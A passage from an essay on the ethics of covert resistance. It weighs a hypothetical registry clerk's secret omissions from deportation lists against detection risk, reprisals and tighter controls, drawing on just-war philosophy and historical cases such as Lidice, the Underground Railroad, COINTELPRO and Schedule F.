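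Another reason to expect error applies even if people's estimates are right on average. Suppose ten clerks in similar offices each face a 10 per cent monthly risk of detection. Some guess 5 per cent and others 15. Those who guess 5 are more likely to resist, so most of the clerks who do resist will have underestimated the danger.

Because the risk accumulates, a small error in the monthly figure can produce a large error in the result. If the true risk is 10 per cent and the clerk believes it is 5, the chance of ruining the register is 5 per cent, not 18. The omissions would save eight families on average instead of 13, a smaller proportional loss. Overconfidence therefore does more damage to long all-or-nothing plans than to divisible ones.

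Defenders of the clerk can reply that nobody is better placed to make the estimate, because the clerk knows how often and how carefully the office checks its lists, while an outside adviser would have to guess. Experience with secrecy may also help. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison officer between the US military and the CIA, who suggested that some people keep secrets professionally and do it well. Carmille kept up his deception for about three years, and his background in intelligence probably helped.

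The clerk can also learn about the risk from each month that passes without discovery. A clerk with a 5 per cent monthly risk has a 54 per cent chance of getting through a year undiscovered, compared with 28 per cent for a clerk with a 10 per cent risk. A clerk who at first thought the two risks equally likely should, after a year without discovery, put the probability of the lower one at about two in three. This evidence is not strong, and it would be misleading if the authority had already noticed the omissions and was waiting to see who else was involved.

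The reply is convincing about the office's routine checks, but those are only part of the risk. The clerk may not know about checks that the authority keeps secret from its own staff, or about an informer in the building. Carmille understood his own service as well as anyone, but the danger came from an investigation outside it. Knowing the office also does little to help the clerk judge the second factor, such as whether the police have another list of addresses.

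As a precaution, the clerk could reasonably ask whether the act would still be justified if the monthly risk were double the estimate. At a monthly risk of 10 per cent, the omissions would still save eight families on average, so they would easily be justified if they endangered nobody else. Ruining the register would have only a 5 per cent chance of success, so it would be hard to defend if exposure endangered the clerk's colleagues.

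## Whether backlash and tighter controls count against the act

In *De Regno*, a thirteenth-century treatise on kingship, Thomas Aquinas advised people to put up with a moderately bad tyrant for a while, because moving against him could make things worse for everyone else. If the attempt failed, the tyrant would "rage the more". If it succeeded, the people might split into factions, or whoever had helped them might seize power and oppress them more harshly, for fear of meeting the same end. Aquinas told the story of an old woman in Syracuse who prayed for the tyrant Dionysius to live. As a girl she had wished a harsh ruler dead, and each of the two rulers since then had been worse than the last.

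He also argued against letting private individuals kill tyrants on their own judgement. Wicked people find a good king's rule as burdensome as a tyrant's, and they are more willing than good people to risk killing a ruler. If such killings were generally permitted, a country would probably lose more good kings than tyrants.

The warning about successors hardly applies to the registry clerk, who is not trying to replace anyone, but the warning about an angrier tyrant does apply. The modern Catechism likewise forbids armed resistance that would provoke worse disorders. Neither text explains how to weigh harm that the resister provokes but the tyrant inflicts.

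### Three effects of exposure

Suppose an inspector discovers the clerk's omissions in the tenth month, when the clerk has already kept nine families off the lists. Exposure might have three effects:

- The police collect the omitted families who are still at home. This defeats the clerk's own aim, so it bears on the chance of success.
- The authority sends two of the clerk's colleagues to a labour camp because it suspects them of helping. This is new harm to other people, so it bears on proportionality.
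- The registry makes a second official check every list and stops accepting written appeals. A typist who has been secretly misspelling addresses can no longer do so, and families with a legal claim to exemption lose their hearing. This bears on whether resistance as a whole succeeds.

The clerk could therefore save every family they tried to save and still leave more people on the trains, if the new check stopped enough rescues by others.

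To avoid counting an effect twice, we can compare what would happen to each person affected if the clerk acted and if the clerk did nothing. The office would have deported the nine families anyway, so catching them undoes their rescue but does no further harm, unless the police treat them worse for having escaped the list. The two colleagues would have kept their freedom, so their imprisonment counts against the act. The deportation of a family that the typist would have saved also counts against it, but we can record this as either a lost rescue or a deportation, not both.

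The omissions that discovery prevents are not losses caused by the clerk, because the office would have deported those families if the clerk had never begun. If exposure in the tenth month prevents 15 more omissions, but the police catch none of the nine families already omitted, the clerk has saved nine families. Subtracting the 15 to get a net loss of six would be a mistake. The average of 13.5 families saved over two years, at a monthly detection risk of 5 per cent, already allows for the omissions stopping on discovery, so deducting them would count them twice.

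### Whether reprisals are the authority's own wrong

Many people would object to holding the colleagues' imprisonment against the clerk, because the officials who ordered it could have chosen not to. The law of war supports this objection. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that this law prohibits all reprisals against civilians, so an occupying army cannot justify shooting villagers as a response to sabotage. And if reprisals counted against resisters, an authority could make resistance wrong by threatening enough hostages. This is a version of the "might is right" objection to the success condition.

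*Proportionality in the Morality of War* (Hurka 2005) gives a similar example from self-defence. A person fights off an attacker, who then vents his frustration on weaker victims. The later attacks would not have happened if the person had not fought back, but that does not make fighting back wrong, and many people would say that the attacker alone is responsible for them.

The example helps the clerk less than it seems to. Hurka finds the worry about knock-on violence much more persuasive when a third party intervenes than when a nation defends itself, and the clerk is a third party. The clerk could reply that the families would be entitled to hide and ask for help, and that the clerk is only giving that help. But a person who helps one group can still have duties to another, including colleagues in the same office.

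### Conditional threats

Authorities often announce reprisals in advance, which makes them conditional threats. Philosophers discuss such threats as the "problem of bloodless invasion", in which an aggressor promises to kill nobody if its victim gives up territory and political control. Fighting back would lead to deaths that surrender would avoid, and it is not obvious that political independence is worth them.

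Lang approaches the problem through a mugger who threatens to kill his victim unless he gets £50. The mugger threatens the money unconditionally, because he means to have it either way, but he threatens the victim's life only if the victim resists. Some philosophers think the unconditional threat sets the limit on defensive force, so the victim may not kill to keep £50. Lang disagrees, for these reasons:

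1. The victim may resist the theft with minor force, such as a shove.
2. If the victim does so, the mugger will try to kill the victim.
3. The victim may then use lethal force, in defence of a life and not of £50.
4. A victim who knows that this will happen need not wait for it, and may use lethal force at once.

One objection is that the victim could have handed over the money and nobody would have died. Lang replies that the mugger's willingness to kill should not take away the right to resist that the victim already had. Hurka takes the more moderate view that a threat to kill somewhat increases the force a victim may use. If it made no difference, a thief could improve his chances by threatening death without risking more force in return.

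Both arguments concern force against the person who makes the threat, so they do not settle what a resister owes to bystanders whom an authority threatens. The mugger's victim risks their own life by resisting, but if the registry announces that ten prisoners will die for every false list, a clerk who falsifies one risks the prisoners' lives. Lang himself holds that a state with a right to fight must still weigh foreseeable casualties.

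The clerk's situation favours resistance more than a bloodless invasion does, because obedience does not keep everyone alive. The deportations continue whether or not anybody resists. Lang also observes that people prepared to kill to get their way give others little reason to trust their promises. A regime that offers to spare prisoners in return for accurate lists may still shoot them next month on another pretext.

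### Why foreseeable deaths matter whoever causes them

Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, rejects as too strong what he calls the Permissive View, that we may completely ignore harms an enemy commits because we fight, if we do not want it to commit them. He gives an example in which there are two ways to save ten innocent people. One involves killing an innocent person, and the other will lead somebody else to kill a million. If the million deaths do not count, the second method does less harm, so we would be required to choose it. Hurka makes the same point with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. On the Permissive View, NATO would have been permitted to resist the invasion even if it had known that the result would be nuclear war.

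English courts have also held people responsible for what others freely chose to do. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a house unlocked and had to pay for what a burglar stole. In *Lamb v Camden*, council workers broke a water main and damaged a house so badly that the tenant moved out, and squatters then moved in and wrecked it. The court did not hold the council liable for the squatters' damage, because squatting was so unlikely in that neighbourhood. Tighter controls are more like the burglary, because a registry that discovers false lists will almost certainly start checking lists more carefully. A massacre in another city might be unlikely enough to resemble the squatting.

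Bazargan calls the opposite view the Restrictive View and attributes it to Jeff McMahan. It holds that harm should not be given less weight just because somebody else does it. This does not make the resister as responsible as the killers, who intend the deaths that the resister only foresees. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, accepts that proportionality depends partly on how an act's consequences come about. Blaming the resister also does not reduce the killers' blame, since responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

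Bazargan thinks this view is also too strong. The Allies could have given in to Germany's demands and avoided the harm it did while fighting them. If they had to count that harm in full, even the war against Nazi Germany might have been disproportionate.

### Counting provoked harm for less

The middle view is that provoked harm counts, but for less than harm the resister does directly. In symbols, an act is proportionate only if

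*expected benefit ≥ expected direct harm + w × expected provoked harm*

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The Permissive View sets *w* at 0 and the Restrictive View sets it at 1. Hurka could find no argument that settled how large the discount should be or when it should apply, and he left the question open.

One version he describes would not discount the harm from most reprisals. It reduces the weight of a harm only if the victims chose it themselves, or if another person's choice merely affects how much harm the original act does. Suppose a saboteur cuts a district's electricity and the authority refuses to restore the hospital's supply. The patients' deaths would count for less, because the refusal only worsened the effects of the sabotage. If the authority shot hostages instead, their deaths would count in full, because the shooting is a new cause of harm.

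Bazargan argues that the discount also doesn't apply when someone has a special obligation to protect the victims. The police may not release one murderer to hunt down a more prolific one, even if this would save lives, because protecting people from murderers is their job. A promise can create the same kind of obligation. If the clerk borrows an assistant's official stamp after promising her that she won't be harmed, her arrest counts fully against the act.

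Consistency is a reason to keep any discount for harms that other people choose to inflict small. Hurka notes that we readily credit a war with good effects that depend on other people's later decisions. The archivist who leaks the deportation plans hopes that an editor will publish them and that ministers will give way. It would be odd for the archivist to take full credit if the ministers relent but accept almost no responsibility if they predictably punish the staff.

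Schedler (2016), in *Blame for Nazi Reprisals*, argues that resisters who knew that reprisals would follow, or recklessly ignored the danger, could share some of the blame, though always less than the Nazis. He is mainly concerned with reprisals that the resisters could have avoided. He imagines a man whose noisy lawnmower provokes his neighbour into playing music loud enough to disturb the whole street. If the man could fit a free silencer and does not bother, he is partly to blame for the music. Schedler applies this to the sabotage of a railway at Ascq in northern France in 1944, which led to a massacre of local people. Others had already sabotaged the line three times at the same inhabited spot, and he thinks the resisters could have cut it just as effectively somewhere remote.

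This conclusion holds however large the discount is, as long as the deaths count for something. If two acts of sabotage would work equally well but one would provoke a massacre, nothing can justify choosing the one that would. The clerk should therefore avoid methods that make a particular colleague a suspect if another method would work as well.

The case for giving reprisals less weight also depends on the resister not wanting them. According to Schedler, some Communist resisters saw reprisals as a way to recruit members, because the brutality would turn people against the Germans. These resisters could not call the deaths an unwanted side effect, because the deaths were part of their plan.

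### What would have happened anyway

Only the harm that resistance adds can count against it. Bazargan's definition covers only harms that the enemy "would not otherwise commit". The baseline for comparison is therefore what would have happened if the resister had done nothing.

Suppose the typist saves one family a month by misspelling addresses, and the clerk's exposure leads to a new check that stops the misspellings a year before the deportations end. Leaving aside the typist's own risk of discovery, the check prevents 12 rescues. But if the registry was going to introduce the same check six months later anyway, only six of them count against the clerk. If there was an even chance of that, the expected loss is nine rescues, the first six plus half of the other six.

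Doing nothing does not always preserve the present situation. Hurka points out that giving in to aggression can encourage more of it, so one benefit of resisting is to avoid that encouragement. If the lists go through smoothly every month, the deportation office may decide to deport another group. The situation might also have improved without resistance. If the registry was about to relax its checks but keeps them because of the clerk, the clerk has made things worse even though nothing has visibly changed.

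Resisters have a motive to believe that a crackdown was coming anyway. An order or a budget for new inspectors dated before the exposure would be better evidence than their belief. If similar offices that had no scandal all introduced the same check that year, the clerk probably did not cause it.

### When tighter controls are reasonable

Hurka's discount applies to other people's wrongful choices, but tightening controls is not always wrong. Suppose an immigration official in a democracy believes the government is about to send a group of applicants back to be tortured. The official secretly alters their files, but has misread the evidence, and the applicants were never in danger. When the ministry discovers the changes, it requires two officials to approve every file. Genuine refugees now wait months longer for a decision, and staff lose the discretion they had lawfully used to help people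 in difficult cases.

The ministry wrongs nobody by introducing the check, so the official cannot shift responsibility for the delays to a wrongdoer, and the delays should count in full against the act. Bazargan likewise holds that a person may have to answer for harms caused by other people's lawful responses. If a government starts an unjust war, the harms it causes include the other side's attacks on legitimate military targets. The official might be excused for an honest mistake, but the refugees would still face the delays.

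The same can be true even if the official was right about the danger. A legitimate ministry needs accurate files for many purposes, so it has a good reason to stop staff from secretly altering them, even if one of its decisions was wrong. A deportation registry is different, because a check whose only purpose is to make sure no family escapes is part of the same wrong as the deportations.

Covert resisters have to allow for backlash and tighter controls before they act. The more legitimate the authority and the weaker the evidence of wrongdoing, the less they should discount the expected harm from new controls.

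### How many lost rescues would cancel the clerk's

A rough calculation shows when the clerk would do more harm than good. Suppose exposure would end *L* rescues that colleagues would otherwise carry out. Over two years, the clerk's expected gain is 13.5 families and, with a 71 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.71 × *L*. The loss exceeds the gain when *L* is more than about 19 (13.5 ÷ 0.71), and fewer families would then escape on average than if the clerk had done nothing.

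This figure depends only on the monthly risk, not on how long the clerk continues. Each month the clerk has a 95 per cent chance of saving a family and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, an average of 19 families for every discovery (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the clerk stopped after six months, the average number of families saved would fall to about five and the chance of exposure to 26 per cent, but the break-even point would still be 19.

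| Monthly detection risk | Families saved on average in two years | Chance of exposure in two years | Lost rescues that cancel the gain | The same, if lost rescues count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2 | 21% | 99 | 198 |
| 2% | 18.8 | 38% | 49 | 98 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 71% | 19 | 38 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 92% | 9 | 18 |

If the clerk thinks the monthly risk is 5 per cent and it is really 10, the break-even point is 9, not 19. The last column sets *w* at one half because the authority, not the clerk, deports the families whom colleagues can no longer save. This weight is generous to the clerk, because the clerk still takes full credit for saving other families from the same deportations.

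Colleagues run their own risk of discovery, which limits how many of their rescues the clerk's discovery could prevent. Suppose several clerks each leave off one family a month, each with a 5 per cent monthly risk of discovery, and that when the registry discovers one of them, it stops all their omissions from that month on. One clerk working alone would save 13.5 families on average over two years. Two clerks would save 16.9 between them, three 17.6, and four 17.4, so each additional clerk adds less, and the fourth slightly reduces the total.

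A clerk who knew that three colleagues were already leaving families off the lists would therefore do better to leave the rescues to them. But the colleagues are hiding what they do, so the clerk may believe that nobody else is resisting. The clerk can at least consider whether exposure would lead to checks on one desk or on the whole registry. If only the clerk's own lists would be checked, the colleagues' rescues would continue.

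The calculation covers only families on the deportation lists. It leaves out the two colleagues in the labour camp, whose suffering is hard to convert into a number of families, and it counts the loss of written appeals only where an appeal would have succeeded. It also treats all the families as interchangeable. The families the typist would have saved never agreed to give up their chance of escape for those the clerk was trying to save, and they might reasonably object even if the total number of rescues went up.

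Breaking even is also a very low standard. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes a purely consequentialist test, under which a war is proportionate if its total benefits even slightly exceed its total harms, however either comes about. A clerk whose omissions saved 13.5 families on average and prevented the rescue of 13 others would pass an equivalent test. But the clerk would be exposing 13 families to deportation, and colleagues to punishment, for an average net gain of half a family.

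## What happened after secret resistance was exposed

Whether the registry clerk does more good than harm depends partly on how many other rescues an exposure would end. There is little direct evidence about such exposures. Researchers know most about assassinations and coups, which people plan in secret but carry out in public, so researchers can count both failures and successes.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

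On 8 November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall, 13 minutes after Hitler had finished a speech early and left. It killed eight people. Georg Elser, a carpenter acting alone, had hidden in the hall on more than thirty nights to hollow out a pillar for the bomb.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Jones and Olken used this kind of luck to estimate the effects of killing a leader. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways, so simply comparing them would be misleading. But once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, chance largely decides whether the leader dies. Jones and Olken therefore compared countries whose leader died in an attack with countries whose leader survived one. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attackers used their weapons in 251 of these, and about 24 per cent of those attacks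 (59) killed the leader.

A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt to kill one. The killing of a democratic leader had no comparable effect.

The 13 points are the difference between success and failure, but someone deciding whether to attack needs to compare an attempt with no attempt. Suppose a failed attempt lowers the chance of democracy by *f* percentage points. A successful one then raises it by 13 − *f*. With a 24 per cent chance of success, the average effect of an attempt is 0.24 × (13 − *f*) − 0.76 × *f*, or about 3 − *f*. An attempt would therefore make democracy more likely on average only if failure lowered the chance by less than about three points.

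Jones and Olken also compared both groups with similar countries where nobody had attacked the leader. This comparison is less reliable because chance did not decide which countries had an attempt. The results suggested that successful attacks account for most of the difference and that failed ones may slightly reduce the chance of democracy. Neither estimate is precise, because there were so few deaths to study.

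The 24 per cent also leaves out plots that the police discovered before anyone used a weapon, so it measures the chance that an attempt succeeds if it stays hidden long enough to be carried out. If the police had discovered half of all plots in advance, an assassin's chance of success at the planning stage would have been 12 per cent.

### Purges after failed coups

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, and nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships. *The Morning After* points out that failure is often partly due to bad luck, such as poor weather or a weak network connection. After a failed coup, the surviving ruler has to decide whom to punish.

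Earlier research had found large, indiscriminate purges of the army or the ruling party after failed coups. In Ethiopia, for example, Mengistu Haile Mariam purged the Derg, the military committee that governed the country, after a failed coup in the 1970s. *The Morning After* summarises a study of cabinet members, a group closer to the ruler. The study followed more than 23,000 of them in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016. Autocrats removed more ministers after a failed coup, concentrating on senior ministers and those in strategic posts. They apparently chose people who could threaten them next time, whether or not those people had been behind the coup.

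Purges seem to help autocrats stay in power. Those who punish more people after surviving a coup tend to last longer, but democratic leaders who do the same gain no such advantage. Dictators also tend to concentrate power in their own hands in the years after a failed coup.

Some political scientists have argued that a failed coup can push a dictator towards reform by showing that somebody may try again. Later work on Africa attributed that result to quirks in how the data recorded coups, and concluded that failed attempts more often entrench the existing regime.

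It is harder to tell how much of a purge is caused by the coup attempt it follows. Authoritarian rulers purged their armed forces at least 1,007 times between 1965 and 2005, often without any coup. In Turkey, officers tried to seize power on the night of 15 July 2016 and had failed by morning. The next day the authorities suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors, and over the next two years they dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree. Nobody could have investigated 2,700 people overnight, so officials must have drawn up much of the list earlier. The coup attempt gave the government an opportunity to dismiss people it already distrusted. Some of them might have lost their jobs anyway, but probably more slowly and with a better chance of appeal.

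These findings apply only loosely to someone like the clerk. Many coup plotters are the ruler's rivals and want power for themselves, and a ruler has more to fear from a disloyal general than from a clerk who leaves a name off a list.

### Heydrich and Lidice

Reinhard Heydrich, one of the main organisers of the murder of Europe's Jews, took charge of the German-occupied Czech lands in September 1941. The Czechoslovak government in exile sent two soldiers from Britain, Jozef Gabčík and Jan Kubiš, to kill him. They landed by parachute in December, and Czech families hid them for five months. On 27 May 1942 they ambushed Heydrich's open car in Prague. Gabčík's gun jammed, but Kubiš threw a bomb, and Heydrich died of his wounds on 4 June.

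Resistance leaders in Prague had guessed what the soldiers were planning. In May they radioed London and asked the government to call it off, warning that the Germans would kill thousands of people in revenge.

They were right about the reprisals. On 10 June German police shot 173 men in the village of Lidice. They sent the women to a concentration camp, and the SS later gassed most of the children. A letter had led the Gestapo to suspect a family in the village, but nobody there had taken part in the attack. Two weeks later the Germans killed all the adults of a smaller settlement, Ležáky, where resisters had kept a radio transmitter. Courts martial sentenced more than 1,300 Czechs to death that summer, and some estimates put the total killed in the reprisals at about 5,000.

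The reprisals also helped the Gestapo find the assassins. The Germans offered a large reward and threatened to kill the families of anyone who sheltered them. On 16 June Karel Čurda, another parachutist, went to the Gestapo and named households that had helped. Two days later troops surrounded the Prague church where Gabčík, Kubiš and five others were hiding, and all seven died. One visible success can raise the risk of detection for every hidden member of a network, because reprisals give frightened people a reason to talk. An organiser who treats that risk as fixed will miss this effect.

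Many Czechs would have died under the occupation even if Heydrich had not been assassinated. German courts had sentenced several hundred people to death within weeks of his arrival, and only the additional killings count as backlash. The destruction of Lidice was almost certainly backlash, because the German authorities announced it as punishment for the assassination.

These reprisals followed an operation that succeeded in killing Heydrich. The government in exile had also wanted to show the Allies that Czechs were resisting. On 5 August 1942 Britain declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the Munich agreement of 1938, in which it had accepted Germany's annexation of the Czech borderlands. The assassination may have contributed to this decision, but the two governments had been negotiating over it since before the attack. A success condition limited to whether Heydrich would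 die would have left out most of what worried the leaders in Prague.

### Frederick Douglass and the "upperground railroad"

Authorities can also respond by becoming more watchful. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838, but his 1845 autobiography did not reveal how. He complained that some abolitionists had turned the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape, into an "upperground railroad" by talking about it so openly. He argued that enslaved people learned nothing from these declarations, while slaveholders became more watchful and better able to recapture those who fled.

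Douglass gave examples in his second autobiography, ten years later. In March 1849 Henry Brown had escaped from Richmond, Virginia, by having himself posted to Philadelphia in a wooden crate. Abolitionists celebrated the story, and Brown became famous as Henry "Box" Brown. Without the publicity, Douglass wrote, "we might have had a thousand Box Browns per annum". Ellen Craft had escaped by dressing as a white man and travelling with her husband William, who posed as her slave. Douglass thought this method could never work again, because every slaveholder had heard about it.

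Some evidence supports his view. Samuel Smith, the white shopkeeper who had sent Brown's crate, tried to send more people north the same way in May 1849. The authorities intercepted the crates, and Smith went to prison. But the figure of a thousand escapes a year was rhetorical. Posting people in crates was dangerous, and carriers might soon have noticed regular shipments of heavy boxes even if nobody had published anything.

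Douglass's objection to revealing methods holds even when an escape has already succeeded. Brown was safe in Philadelphia, so the publicity did not undo his rescue, but it harmed people who might have used a crate after him. Stories of escape also brought the movement money and new helpers, benefits Douglass did not mention in his complaint. Abolitionists could have had most of those benefits by describing slavery and the courage of those who fled, without revealing the method. Douglass did this himself until slavery had ended. In 1881 he explained that he had taken a train north with a free Black sailor's papers.

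### Doctors who misled insurers

In the United States, health insurers often refuse to pay for care that a doctor thinks a patient needs. The doctor can appeal, accept the refusal or mislead the insurer. In 1998, Matthew Wynia and colleagues wrote to a random national sample of practising physicians to ask about misleading insurers, and 720 (64 per cent) replied. They published the survey in 2000.

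The survey asked about three tactics: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting symptoms the patient did not have. In the previous year, 39 per cent of the doctors had used at least one of them "sometimes" or more often. Of these doctors, 54 per cent said they did so more often than five years earlier. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to use the tactics.

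Doctors could answer the survey without admitting anything to an insurer, so it included acts that nobody had discovered. It could not show how often the deception worked, because the questions were about what doctors did and insurers may have rejected some of the claims. Some doctors may also have hidden their conduct from the researchers.

It is hard to find good evidence that insurers responded to doctors' deception by no longer trusting their descriptions and demanding test results, second opinions or advance approval. Insurers who suspect exaggeration could be expected to do this, and it would burden honest doctors and their patients. Insurers had already been reviewing doctors' decisions for years to control spending. In November 1999 UnitedHealth, one of the largest, announced that it would stop requiring approval for most treatments. Its reviews cost about $100 million a year, and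 it was approving 99 per cent of requests. The cost of checking can therefore limit how far insurers tighten controls, even when cheating is common.

Controls can also encourage deception. In 2002 Rachel Werner and colleagues reported on a survey that gave doctors invented cases of patients whose insurers had refused to pay. Doctors were more willing to approve of misleading the insurer when an appeal would take longer or was less likely to succeed. Insurers that respond to deception by slowing appeals may therefore lead to more of it. It would then be difficult to tell from the figures whether the controls were a response to deception or a cause of it.

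### American officials after 2017

After Donald Trump became president in 2017, some officials worked against his policies in secret. In September 2018 *The New York Times* published an anonymous article by an official who claimed to belong to a resistance inside the administration. In 2020 James Jeffrey, the outgoing envoy for Syria, told a journalist that his team had kept American leaders from learning how many American troops were still in Syria.

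On 21 October 2020 Trump signed an order creating Schedule F, a category of career officials with influence over policy whom agencies could dismiss without the usual procedures. By the end of his term only two agencies had submitted plans, according to Lawfare, and no agency had moved anyone into the category. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. Trump revived it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the category is now called Schedule Policy/Career.

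The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, issued the final regulation in February 2026. In June the president signed an order moving the first positions. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions, held by about 8,000 employees. OPM had expected about 50,000. By August the State Department was looking for more positions to convert, as Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*.

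Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the schedule in several lawsuits. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of them three weeks after the June order, argues that the schedule strips career staff of protections that Congress required. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) describes an October ruling against the government, but that ruling concerned a separate practice of dismissing staff by appealing directly to the president's constitutional powers.

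Resistance is one of several reasons given in the official explanations. The January 2025 order accused federal workers of "resisting and undermining" their leaders' policies, according to E&E News' *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who ‘thwart’ him*. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), emphasises misconduct and poor performance. It notes that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct.

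The fullest case is in the final regulation *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), issued by the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Its section "Bureaucratic Resistance Is Evident" argues that officials who obstruct an elected president undermine democracy. The examples include press reports of "malicious compliance", meaning obedience designed to defeat an order's purpose, and leaks of two of OPM's own draft rules. It also cites research on Environmental Protection Agency staff who enforced clean air rules more strictly than the Reagan administration wanted. Of the 40,500 public comments on the proposal, 94 per cent opposed it, and several objected that OPM had not shown that resistance was widespread.

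Even if all of OPM's examples are accurate, they do not show that hidden resistance after 2017 caused the new rules. Several date from 2025, after Trump had revived the schedule. Others involved open resistance. One official emailed her entire agency that she would not help carry out what she called illegal orders, and staff at a small development agency refused to let government cost-cutters into their building. OPM also wrote that it would defer to the president's judgement about poor performance, misconduct and corruption even if its own evidence were unpersuasive.

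The new rules also do not closely match the best-known act of resistance, because the author of the anonymous article, Miles Taylor, was a political appointee whom the president could already dismiss at will. The choice of positions does not obviously follow past resistance either. Bednar found that the president's budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. He thinks the administration may have started with senior managers because including them would be easiest to defend in court.

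There is better evidence that resistance was part of the motive. In 2022 James Sherk, who had developed Schedule F as a White House adviser, published a collection of examples of career staff obstructing Trump's policies. But the wish to make dismissals easier was older than the resistance. In 2017 Congress loosened job protections at the Department of Veterans Affairs after an earlier scandal over falsified patient waiting lists. Resistance most likely strengthened the case for controls that the administration had other reasons to want. It is impossible to tell how much weaker the controls would have been without it.

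Whatever caused the change, it affects employees who never resisted. Reclassified employees can no longer appeal against dismissal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, they also lose the right to take complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, and their own agencies will hear those complaints instead. This makes lawful objection riskier, so a future official with a serious concern will find it easier to claim that secrecy was the last resort.

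Open dissent has not been safe either. Wagner (2026) reports in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* that seven EPA employees were fired after signing a public "declaration of dissent" and are suing to get their jobs back. They say the agency chose them because they had fewer protections than other signatories.

### When a crackdown strengthens resistance

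A harsh response can also help the resisters. Slaveholders complained for decades about people who helped runaways, then persuaded Congress to pass the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Anyone who helped a runaway could be imprisoned and fined up to $1,000, and ordinary citizens had to join in captures when officials asked. Many Northerners who had ignored slavery now saw officials seize their neighbours. In 1854 the government needed troops to take one runaway, Anthony Burns, through the crowds in Boston and back to Virginia. Massachusetts then passed a stronger law to protect people accused of being runaways, and slaveholders never recovered another person from the state.

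Two studies of indiscriminate military force reached opposite conclusions about whether it weakens resistance. Jason Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled. The shelling was fairly haphazard, which makes the comparison more reliable. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) studied American bombing in South Vietnam, where planners used computer-generated security scores for each hamlet. Because the computer rounded the scores, nearly identical hamlets could receive different ratings and different amounts of bombing. The more heavily bombed hamlets became more active in supporting the communist insurgency.

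Both designs provide stronger evidence than a collection of anecdotes, so the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the wars. A resister therefore cannot assume that reprisals will win people over. Even when they do, the support may come too late to help those who suffered the reprisals. The backlash against the Fugitive Slave Act did not free Burns, whose supporters had to buy his freedom the following year.

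A crackdown can win support for the resistance only if people hear about it and blame the authority. If the registry quietly sends two clerks to a labour camp, few people outside the office may find out.

### Exposure that led to reform

Some leaks have led to reform. On 8 March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took its files and posted copies anonymously to newspapers. The files showed that the FBI was spying on lawful political groups. One included the name of COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt such groups. The FBI formally ended the programme that April, a Senate committee investigated it in 1975 and 1976, and the Attorney General issued new limits on domestic surveillance. About 200 agents searched for the burglars but never identified them. Most of the burglars came forward more than forty years later.

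The FBI ended the programme partly because it feared further disclosures, so the link between the burglary and the reform is unusually clear. The Senate inquiry had several causes, including Watergate and newspaper reports about the CIA. The FBI also responded to the burglary by improving security and closing many of its small offices.

Snowden's leaks led to both reform and tighter controls. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The agency also began requiring two people to be present for some work that Snowden had been able to do alone. Anyone who later planned to copy files the same way was less likely to succeed.

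An authority may even discover a leaker and do nothing. During the Watergate scandal, Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, secretly helped *Washington Post* reporters investigate President Nixon's administration. In October 1972, Nixon's chief of staff told him that Felt was leaking. They decided not to act openly against Felt because he knew too much and might reveal it all. A clerk, who would have known less, would not have had this protection.

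In *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, Delmas uses Felt's case to dispute the claim that covert tactics alienate the public. She rightly notes that research on the drawbacks of violent protest does not apply to secrecy, and adds that Felt's anonymity created no sympathy for Nixon. Her other example is doctors who secretly provide abortions where they are illegal. But both examples concern public opinion, and the clerk has more to fear from the registry than from the public. Even if voters are unmoved, exposure of a deception can deprive other families of their chance to escape.

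### Why the success rates of mass campaigns do not transfer

The best-known figures on resistance come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of these, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later extended the data to 627 campaigns up to 2019 and found that success had become rarer. Of the campaigns since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of the nonviolent ones and about 8 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded.

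The one in three chance of success cannot be assumed to apply to the clerk, even though the clerk is also nonviolent, because the data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and so contain no lone clerks, forgers or small networks. Success in the data also means achieving an all-or-nothing aim, such as removing a government, while the clerk hopes to save one family at a time.

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation for the high success rate of nonviolent campaigns makes those campaigns an even worse comparison for secret resistance. They argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed mainly because they attract many people from different parts of society. Large crowds disrupt the economy, and soldiers hesitate to shoot when their own relatives may be among the protesters. None of this can happen if nobody knows about the resistance. Secret acts can support an open campaign, for example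 by warning its leaders of arrests, but the campaign's success rate doesn't measure how often those warnings work.

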